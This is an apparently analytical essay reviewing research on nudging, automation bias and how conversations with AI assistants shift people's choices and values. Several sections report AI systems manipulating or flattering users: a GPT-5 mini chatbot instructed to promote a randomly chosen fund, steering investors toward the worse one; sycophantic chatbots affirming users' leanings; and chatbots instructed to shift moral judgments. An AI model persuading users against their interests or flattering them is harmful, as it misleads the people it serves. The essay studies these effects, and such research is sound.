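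Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) bases an objection on this variation. It points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive, yet the correction models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects. If that curve is centred near zero, about half the true effects must be negative, and the models treat those results as unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The post then averages only the positive half of each fitted curve and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This step is less persuasive, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, which the post reports for one of the models, that average is about 0.4 by arithmetic alone. The post makes a good case that nudges differ widely, but someone choosing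 a nudge doesn't know in advance which half it will fall in.

Comparing journals with government records avoids some of this dispute. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, an increase of a third, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units, an increase of 8%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small studies. Even 1.4 points may be slightly high, because Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive signs that results in which nudges backfired were missing from the units' reports as well. They also checked 32 plans that one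 unit had written before its trials, and 28 didn't specify a sample size.

Newer estimates haven't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that found an average effect of 0.27. One correction for publication bias changed that to 0.29, and another to 0.004. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training and found an average effect of 0.17, or 0.06 after correction. For climate change interventions that don't pay people, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) report in their title "no evidence" of effectiveness after correction.

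All these studies measured whether people did what the designer intended. A default that changes what 40 people in 100 choose has the same effect size whether it saved them from filling in a tedious form or led them away from what they wanted.

### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein anticipated the worry that designers would impose their own tastes. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of this standard. The first covers people who admit they lack self-control, so it leaves out many nudges. The second relies on what people would judge if they made no errors, which lets the designer decide what counts as an error.

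Sugden first made this argument in an earlier paper, and Sunstein (2017) replied in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* by distinguishing between cases. Sometimes people know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a clear airport sign helps a traveller find her gate. Sometimes people want help with self-control, like a smoker who asks friends to hide the cigarettes. The "as judged by themselves" standard works well in both cases because the person's judgment existed before the nudge, but it is harder to apply when the nudge shapes that judgment.

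*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) discusses Sunstein's own example of how this happens. Mary's employer enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in the Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, and she prefers that. If the employer asks Mary afterward whether the default suited her, she will say yes in both worlds. The employer can't use her answer to choose a default, because her answer depends on the default already set. Asking her beforehand would help only if she had a preference then.

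Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't give a single answer in such cases. He responds by treating welfare as the goal and people's own judgments as central but not conclusive evidence about it. The employer might then look at Mary's medical costs and savings and ask which plan would make her life go better. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden replies that this gives designers room to pursue their own aims. If preferences depend on the context, designers can't use them to judge which context to adopt.

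Sugden is right that the standard has changed, since an employer who weighs Mary's costs against her coverage is no longer relying only on her judgment. But the original standard can still rule out some defaults. If Mary would want to leave a plan without hospital cover even after starting in it, the employer has a good reason not to make that plan the default. The employer still has to choose between Bronze and Gold on other grounds, and should admit that.

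The same problem affects an assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If it drafts calendars with free Sundays and she gets used to them, she may approve, but she might have approved just as readily of calendars full of Sunday shifts, with larger savings for school fees.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Mary's preferences look stable within each world, and an experiment from 2003 shows how that can happen. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed American business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay. The digits were plainly irrelevant, but students with high numbers offered far more:

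| | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $9 | $26 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |

Yet the students ranked the products sensibly. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness. The first number is arbitrary, but people set their later prices in relation to it, so the prices fit together. In another experiment, volunteers named the payment they would accept to listen to an unpleasant noise. They asked for about 60 cents on average if they had first considered 50 cents, and about 40 if they had first considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

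Later attempts to repeat these experiments, including a 2012 study of ordinary goods and lotteries and a 2014 study of the noises, have found much weaker effects. We shouldn't expect a stray number to triple what people will pay. But even a modest effect would show why consistency is poor evidence that a preference is someone's own. Economists' consistency tests compare a person's choices with each other, so a student who started from $80 could pass as easily as one who started from $10.

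An assistant could produce this kind of consistency unintentionally. Suppose its first draft gives the mother two free weekends a month. She may come to think of one as too few and three as generous, then answer every later request accordingly. Her answers would agree with one another and with the assistant's model of her, even though the number two came from the assistant's draft.

### Boosts and forced choices

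Critics of nudging often prefer boosts, which train a skill that people can use for their own purposes. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) argue for this change in *Moving from nudging to boosting*. One well-known boost teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 who don't have it. So only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer. From the percentages alone, many people conclude that a woman who tests positive almost certainly has it.

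A woman who has learned this method can use it on the next test too, whatever she decides about screening. She also knows that someone has taught her something, so she can reject it. But boosts take time and interest, which a default doesn't require. How their effects compare is also unclear, since Kaiser and colleagues' overall averages combine the two. And a boost is most useful where there is a right answer. Counting would help Mary estimate her chance of a hospital bill, but it wouldn't help her decide how much peace of mind is worth.

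Another alternative is active choice, which has no default and requires people to pick an option. One American company required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. It later switched to ordinary enrolment, which left people out unless they signed up. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues compared the two groups in 2009 and found that the requirement had raised enrolment after three months by 28 percentage points. Most of those extra savers probably wanted to join but would otherwise have put it off.

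Active choice gives better evidence of what people want than a default does, because nobody can end up with an option just by forgetting to choose. But the options still have to be worded and ordered somehow, which can affect the answer, and active choice works badly for people who have no preference. Someone who can't rank two health plans will tick a box if she must, and the record will look just like a firm decision. Repeated choices are also tiring, and an assistant that asked the mother about every weekend would soon become another demand on her time.

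### How to tell which choices can be improved

If neither satisfaction nor consistency identifies a person's preference, designers need another way to tell when a choice has gone wrong. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully understood the person's aims and pursued them with perfect skill would choose differently. They argue that researchers can look for misunderstood facts and failures to find the best option, but can't show that someone has the wrong aims. For example, if a person knows exactly what sugary drinks do to her health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, more facts about health can't show that she is wrong.

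Experiments with more than 4,000 people compared three ways of detecting choices that could be improved. A typical task offered $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The certain sum was worth more on average in half of these tasks, but people in the main analysis took it 74% of the time. This caution could be a preference or a mistake.

One way to check whether people understand the options is to have them fill in a table with the chances and prizes. Participants got 11% of the tables wrong. Those who filled it in correctly were slightly more cautious, taking the certain sum 75% of the time compared with 67%, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution.

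A second method is to test for the same pattern in a task with a right answer. Participants chose between $14 and "0.5 × $30", with both amounts certain, so taking the $14 was a mistake. Many people made errors that resembled caution, which seemed to suggest that their caution about real gambles was also an error, but some participants had thought the riskless task involved risk. Among those who understood that it didn't, the resemblance largely disappeared, while their caution about real gambles remained.

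The third method asks people how confident they are, on the theory that they can sense a bad decision. It led to the opposite conclusion, that poor decisions caused the *absence* of caution. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people to explain their low confidence, many said they were unsure whether the gamble would pay off. Others found the options almost equally good, or weren't sure what standard to use to compare them.

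Checking people's understanding was the most reliable of the three, but it missed a substantial share of the mistakes in the riskless task. Bernheim and colleagues consider this less harmful than labeling a sound choice as a mistake, which someone then uses to overrule it. An assistant that finds the mother has misread her contract therefore has a good reason to speak up. If she only says she isn't sure about working this Sunday, she may be making a mistake, or she may just find it a close call.

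## When do people let a machine's judgment replace their own?

An assistant that tells a user she has misread her contract may have misread it itself. She could check the contract, but people often skip such checks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

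Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A pilot may miss a slow loss of altitude, even though the altimeter shows it, because the autopilot sounds no alert. An assistant could cause either kind of error. It might tell the mother that her contract requires weekend work when it doesn't. Or it might add a Saturday shift without mentioning her daughter's concert that day, and she might assume there is no clash because it usually warns her.

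These errors count as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's judgment was available. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people don't look at that evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. The weak form resembles negligence, but the strong form worries the researchers more because the person treats the machine as a higher authority than her own judgment.

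### Why people stop checking

People may defer to a machine because checking its answers takes effort. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that automation bias is more likely when doctors have a heavy workload, a complex task or little time. But saving effort can't explain every case. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people sometimes look up enough information to see that the computer is wrong and still follow it.

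Another explanation is trust. When a machine is usually right, people have a good reason to stop checking it, so they are less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Suppose a program makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its user catches eight, so two get through. A better program makes only three errors in 100 cases, but its user has stopped checking, so all three get through. People can also trust a machine too little. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them.

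Responsibility may matter as well. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who accept a system's guidance may be transferring responsibility for the decision to it. If so, holding people accountable for the result should make them less likely to over-rely on automation, and *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which it did. Adding a second person made no difference, since crews over-relied on automation as much as pilots on their own. Someone planning her own weekends answers to no supervisor, so she may lack the protection that accountability gives.

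### What flawed advice does to doctors

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where AI support often helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies comparing doctors' performance with and without AI. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies.

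In one of them, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
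| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show that experience gives only partial protection. They probably don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because real systems make far fewer errors and these readings had no consequences for patients.

Sánchez also describes an experiment on errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, but it suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong.

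Some of this may have little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Language models offer whole diagnoses in fluent prose, which are harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, and the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning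 scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure automation bias alone. Part of it may come from bad advice misleading physicians, and part from the other group having better help. All the physicians had been trained, so the trial also doesn't show whether the training reduced automation bias.

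A later study separates these effects by having each physician answer alone before seeing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. Each physician then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

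In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged its citations more generously. Still, most physicians responded to what looked like evidence rather than deferring blindly, and sometimes that evidence misled them.

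Following imperfect advice can also be sensible. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions about difficult cases. They could improve by deferring to a machine that was right 60% of the time. Deference may also be rarer in real clinics than in experiments. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes specialists wrote about these patients from those about patients who hadn't used the chatbot. This is evidence against specialists copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done if its assessment had been wrong.

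### Skills after the machine is gone

People who let a machine do their checking may get worse at checking without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced software for spotting polyps. It covered 795 procedures from the three months before and 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

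Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that adjusting for the recorded differences may not have been enough. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds polyps, doctors may practise searching less and focus on other parts of the examination. This shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

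A prospective Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, so the software helped them while it was on, but after adjustment their final rate was not detectably better than their first. The two studies used different software and measured different growths, so the Polish result could still be real, but loss of skill now looks far from inevitable.

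Losing skill at managing one's own life is harder to define. A mother who lets an assistant plan every weekend gets less practice at weighing work against family. But there is no measure like a detection rate for that skill, so neither she nor a researcher could easily tell whether it had declined.

### A chatbot with a product to promote

Investments provide a cleaner test of advice, because researchers can make one option better whatever the investor's attitude to risk. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Each fund took a fixed commission from every payment and a percentage of the final balance. The investor ends up with (*x* − *b*)(1 − *a*) times the growth of the index, where *x* is the regular payment, *b* the commission and *a* the percentage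 fee. Since the growth is the same for both funds, only the fees determine which one is better.

Suppose fund A charges €1 plus 10% of the rest of each payment, while fund B charges €5 plus 5% of the rest. It is hard to guess which fund is better, though the calculation is easy. For payments of €100, A leaves 99 × 0.90 = €89.10 and B leaves 95 × 0.95 = €90.25, so B is better however the market performs. For payments of €50, A is better because it leaves €44.10, while B leaves €42.75.

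A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then advised some of the investors, with instructions to promote a randomly chosen fund. The share of investors choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as effective when investors knew that it came from a bank that would profit from their choice. Other participants, who earned a commission if their advice worked, also swayed investors, but less. The bank's chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting that fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one.

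This result partly reflects persuasion, not only automation bias, since the chatbot argued its case in conversation. It still matters for an assistant that corrects its user, because the same ability to persuade produced both the benefit and the harm. Disclosing the bank's interest gave people a reason to be suspicious but no information about which fund was worse.

### A chatbot with nothing to promote

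Unlike the choice about the funds, a choice about giving to charity has no formula. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either after talking to a chatbot or another participant, or without advice. People rated the chatbot as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

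The fund chatbot had instructions to promote one option and the charity chatbot had none, so the two experiments don't show that machines can sway people about facts but not about values. When the researchers asked the charity model directly how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It had adapted to the people it was advising. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so its advice had little chance to change what they did.

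The null result is also consistent with a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the chatbot could have reduced the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. To find out whether people defer to machines about values, researchers would need to test a chatbot that argued for giving more or less. The experiment does show that people can admire a machine's advice without acting on it, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

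### Can people tell when the machine is wrong?

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people misjudge AI advice because it comes without reliable signs of failure. A person can see that a shovel is cracked, and a radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan, so they know when to stop using the tool automatically and start questioning it. But wrong answers from an AI system usually look like right ones. The user knows only roughly how accurate the system is overall, so she can't judge whether to trust a particular answer. On their view, this weakens her autonomy, because she can't tell when following the system serves her own aims.

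The best test of this argument is an experiment that controls whether people learn of the machine's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot. Some had a chatbot that was always right at first, and others had one that was always wrong. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation later trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people didn't learn from the conversations which kind they had, and the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

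Showing doctors signs that a model may be wrong also seems to help them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's score on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three different language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Because they saw both cues together, we can't tell which one helped.

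But people with relevant knowledge can use some signs of whether a model's answer is right, though these signs are incomplete and sometimes misleading. Buijsman and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that people have no useful signs at all. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study mostly resisted wrong answers when the citations didn't seem to support them. The format of a model's explanation matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

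### When no event exposes the mistake

All of these signs depend on there being a right answer. Suppose an assistant studies the mother's calendar and tells her that her career matters more to her than she admits. Her manager could have corrected a mistake about her contract. But if the assistant is wrong about her, she may still accept the description, take more shifts, win a promotion and feel proud of it, which would make her calendar fit the description even better.

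Buijsman and colleagues think that lost competence is easier to notice and repair than values that have changed without the person's awareness. Someone can often recover a skill by working without the system, but she may no longer know which of her values were her own. Part of their evidence, however, is an experiment about facts, in which people classified medical images with a biased AI system and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The researchers could detect this lasting influence only because the images had correct classifications. Showing whether conversations with AI shift values in a similar way requires separate evidence.

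Errors about facts can go unnoticed too. Many wrong diagnoses never come to light, and an investor in the worse fund may never learn what the better one would have paid. But a pathologist or an accountant could find those errors without asking what the patient or investor now thinks. An error about the mother's values leaves less definite evidence. She may feel uneasy or keep cancelling the extra shifts, or her daughter may say that she has changed. Any of these could be a sign that the assistant was wrong, but people also feel uneasy about right decisions, and sometimes they really do change. Her approval is weak evidence too, since people often come to approve of whatever default they were given.

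A traffic light wouldn't solve this, because three language models that agree about what the mother cares about may be drawing the same conclusion from the same calendar. Three models can usefully check a diagnosis because the patient's symptoms and test results are evidence of a fact that doctors could establish.

People might do better with values than with facts, for two reasons. First, they usually know more about what matters to them than Jones and colleagues' participants knew about physics and probability. A separate group who answered the same two-option questions got only 47% right, no better than guessing. Second, in the charity experiment, the amount people first planned to give strongly predicted what they finally gave. A mother who has thought hard about her weekends may dismiss the assistant's theory at once. Someone who has never settled the question is more likely to accept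 it, though if she has no settled value, the theory can't be wrong about it. The danger is greatest for someone who holds a value but has rarely put it into words.

Trust that an assistant has earned on other tasks could make this worse. The assistant has been right about train times, bills and contract clauses for a year, so the mother has good reason to believe it about the next contract clause. She might also trust its claims about what she values, though its record includes no claims of that kind. None of these experiments tested whether trust carries over in this way.

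## Do conversations with AI assistants change what people choose and value?

An assistant can affect what someone chooses without making claims about her values, by agreeing with her or by raising some considerations and leaving out others. Agreement has attracted the most concern because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and support what users already seem to think. This could push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether it does.

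### Advice that brought people closer together

In one experiment, 1,510 American adults each received ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount. After reading each task, participants indicated which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending a little or a lot. They then made their decision, either immediately or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions that made it resemble an ordinary consumer assistant.

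The chatbot favoured the user's side. It gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, and on average it agreed with participants and flattered them in all 30 tasks. Yet the chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, people leaning toward a higher answer made choices about 1.03 standard deviations above those of people leaning toward a lower one. The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the two groups moved by similar amounts. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the groups to move apart.

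The figure of 0.22 may be a little high. Three of the tasks had only two options, and when almost everyone chose the same one, their choices could hardly shift except toward the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann scored these tasks by how certain people felt, the overall convergence fell to 0.13. The groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the evidence was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one task, about the price of two bags of coffee, they seemed to move apart.

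The convergence almost disappeared with a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, which had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Of this version's arguments, 77% supported that leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary version. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, though these are only correlations.

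### Why convergence isn't consistency

Convergence doesn't measure consistency, which depends on how a person's choices compare with her other choices rather than with other people's. Each participant faced a task only once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more consistent. People can even converge while becoming less consistent. Suppose Ann would give a stranger $2 in each of several similar decisions, and Ben would give 50 cents. If they each consult a chatbot about one of these decisions and settle on $1.25, they will agree about that decision, but both will have departed from what they do in all the others.

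When a task has a right answer, convergence can be a sign of improvement, because people who err in opposite directions move closer together as they become more accurate. Participants' answers to these tasks were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Convergence was not detectably different in tasks without a right answer, but there it is much harder to interpret. Some participants may have leaned one way hastily, then reconsidered when the chatbot mentioned something they cared about, such as how much the stranger stood to gain. Others may have taken its advice as a hint about what most people do. After a chat, people with opposite leanings also made more similar guesses about what other participants had chosen.

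The remaining possibility is that the chatbot weakened real differences in what people valued. Two mothers, one inclined to accept weekend shifts and the other to refuse them, might both leave a chat planning to work every second weekend. Each may have found a compromise that suits her better or given up something she wanted to keep. Participants felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but we would expect that in either case. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgment. Their evidence supports this for the tasks with right answers, but for the others we would need to know whether people still endorsed their choices later.

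### A shift toward personal values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly instead of inferring them from choices. They used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values. It contains 57 short portraits, each describing what matters to a person. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

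The portraits cover 19 values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The values form four broad groups. Two have a personal focus, openness to change (including independence and novelty) and self-enhancement (including achievement and power). The other two have a social focus, conservation (including security and tradition) and self-transcendence (including care for others).

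Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so what matters is how they rate one group relative to another. Rahman and colleagues divided the questionnaire into three short versions and calculated a score from each:

score = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (*C* + *T*)/2

Here *O*, *E*, *C* and *T* are a person's average ratings for openness, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of openness and self-enhancement portraits. A person with averages of 4.2, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.8 has a personal focus of 3.9 and a social focus of 4.4, so her score is −0.5. If she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher, her score rises by 0.43.

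In the experiment, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the person involved and completed one version of the questionnaire. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The assistant had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend an answer, and the instructions didn't name any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the third dilemma.

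Right after the second dilemma, people who had talked to an assistant had shifted toward personal values compared with those who had only read the summary. The shift was 0.31 points for Gemini, 0.38 for Claude and 0.43 for ChatGPT, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. In the example above, the ChatGPT shift is equivalent to rating all three self-enhancement portraits one point higher. People mainly reported caring more about things like success and influence, while their ratings for self-transcendence, which measure concern for others, hardly changed. By the end of the third dilemma, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

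Rahman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that commercial models express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which put more weight on personal achievement. That could explain why three different assistants shifted people in the same direction, but the researchers didn't check whether the assistants gave more attention to personal interests in these conversations. People who chatted also spent a few minutes longer on the dilemma than people who read, and the extra thinking may have contributed to the shift.

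A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. A mother who accepts a promotion at the end of a conversation will still have the new job the next day. However, Rahman and colleagues didn't score what participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift affected their advice. The participants were also advising strangers, and they might have held more firmly to their values if the decision had been their own.

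The participants rated the assistants favourably for qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, but these ratings didn't reliably predict whose values had shifted. An assistant's developers therefore couldn't have detected the shift from user satisfaction. Nobody asked participants whether they thought their own values had shifted, so some may have noticed.

Testing only for convergence would also have missed the shift, because people moved in the same direction without their value priorities becoming detectably more alike, as walkers can all drift north while staying equally far apart.

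### A shift that lasted two weeks

People's judgments changed for longer in an experiment where the chatbot was instructed to change them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with the chatbot, which argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For four other acts, a second chatbot kept the conversation away from morality.

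Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had first judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat, and was 6.81 at the return visit. Only 26 people had also judged some acts mildly, and their average rating for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the chat and to 4.67 at the return visit.

Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the later ratings weren't reliably different from the ones just after the chat. Ratings of the control acts also drifted down a little. If we subtract that drift, the chatbot lowered the harsh ratings by 0.47 points at both times, so the effect lasted but didn't grow. Some of the change might have happened anyway, because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings often move that way when people rate the same thing again.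 Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like the chatbot. It is also unclear whether the chats changed people's *values*, as the paper's title states. A person could hear a good excuse for the manager and judge the promotion less harshly while valuing fairness as much as before. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

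The two experiments are compatible, even though one shift lasted two weeks and the other had disappeared by the next task. Teng and colleagues' participants reconsidered the acts they had discussed and may have remembered the arguments, whereas Rahman and colleagues' participants faced a new dilemma that no assistant had discussed with them. A chatbot may durably change what someone thinks about a particular question without changing what she cares about in general.

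### Asking an assistant for a verdict

In these experiments the researchers decided what people would discuss. To study ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a value judgment distorted when it isn't true to the person's own values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job who, after talking to Claude, gives more weight to job titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment she really values.

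A single conversation rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they defined by how far users handed moral judgments over to Claude. In mild cases, users occasionally asked for its opinion on a question of values. In severe cases, they relied on it systematically and said things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

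Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 2,100, while mild ones occurred in about one in 70. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 48,000 severe cases daily. The rates are approximate because a version of Claude rated the conversations. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

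Typically, users asked whether a partner was being manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude gave a firm verdict, which they accepted with little pushback. But a user can ask for a verdict without giving up her own values. She may want an opinion to compare with her own, as she might when asking a friend.

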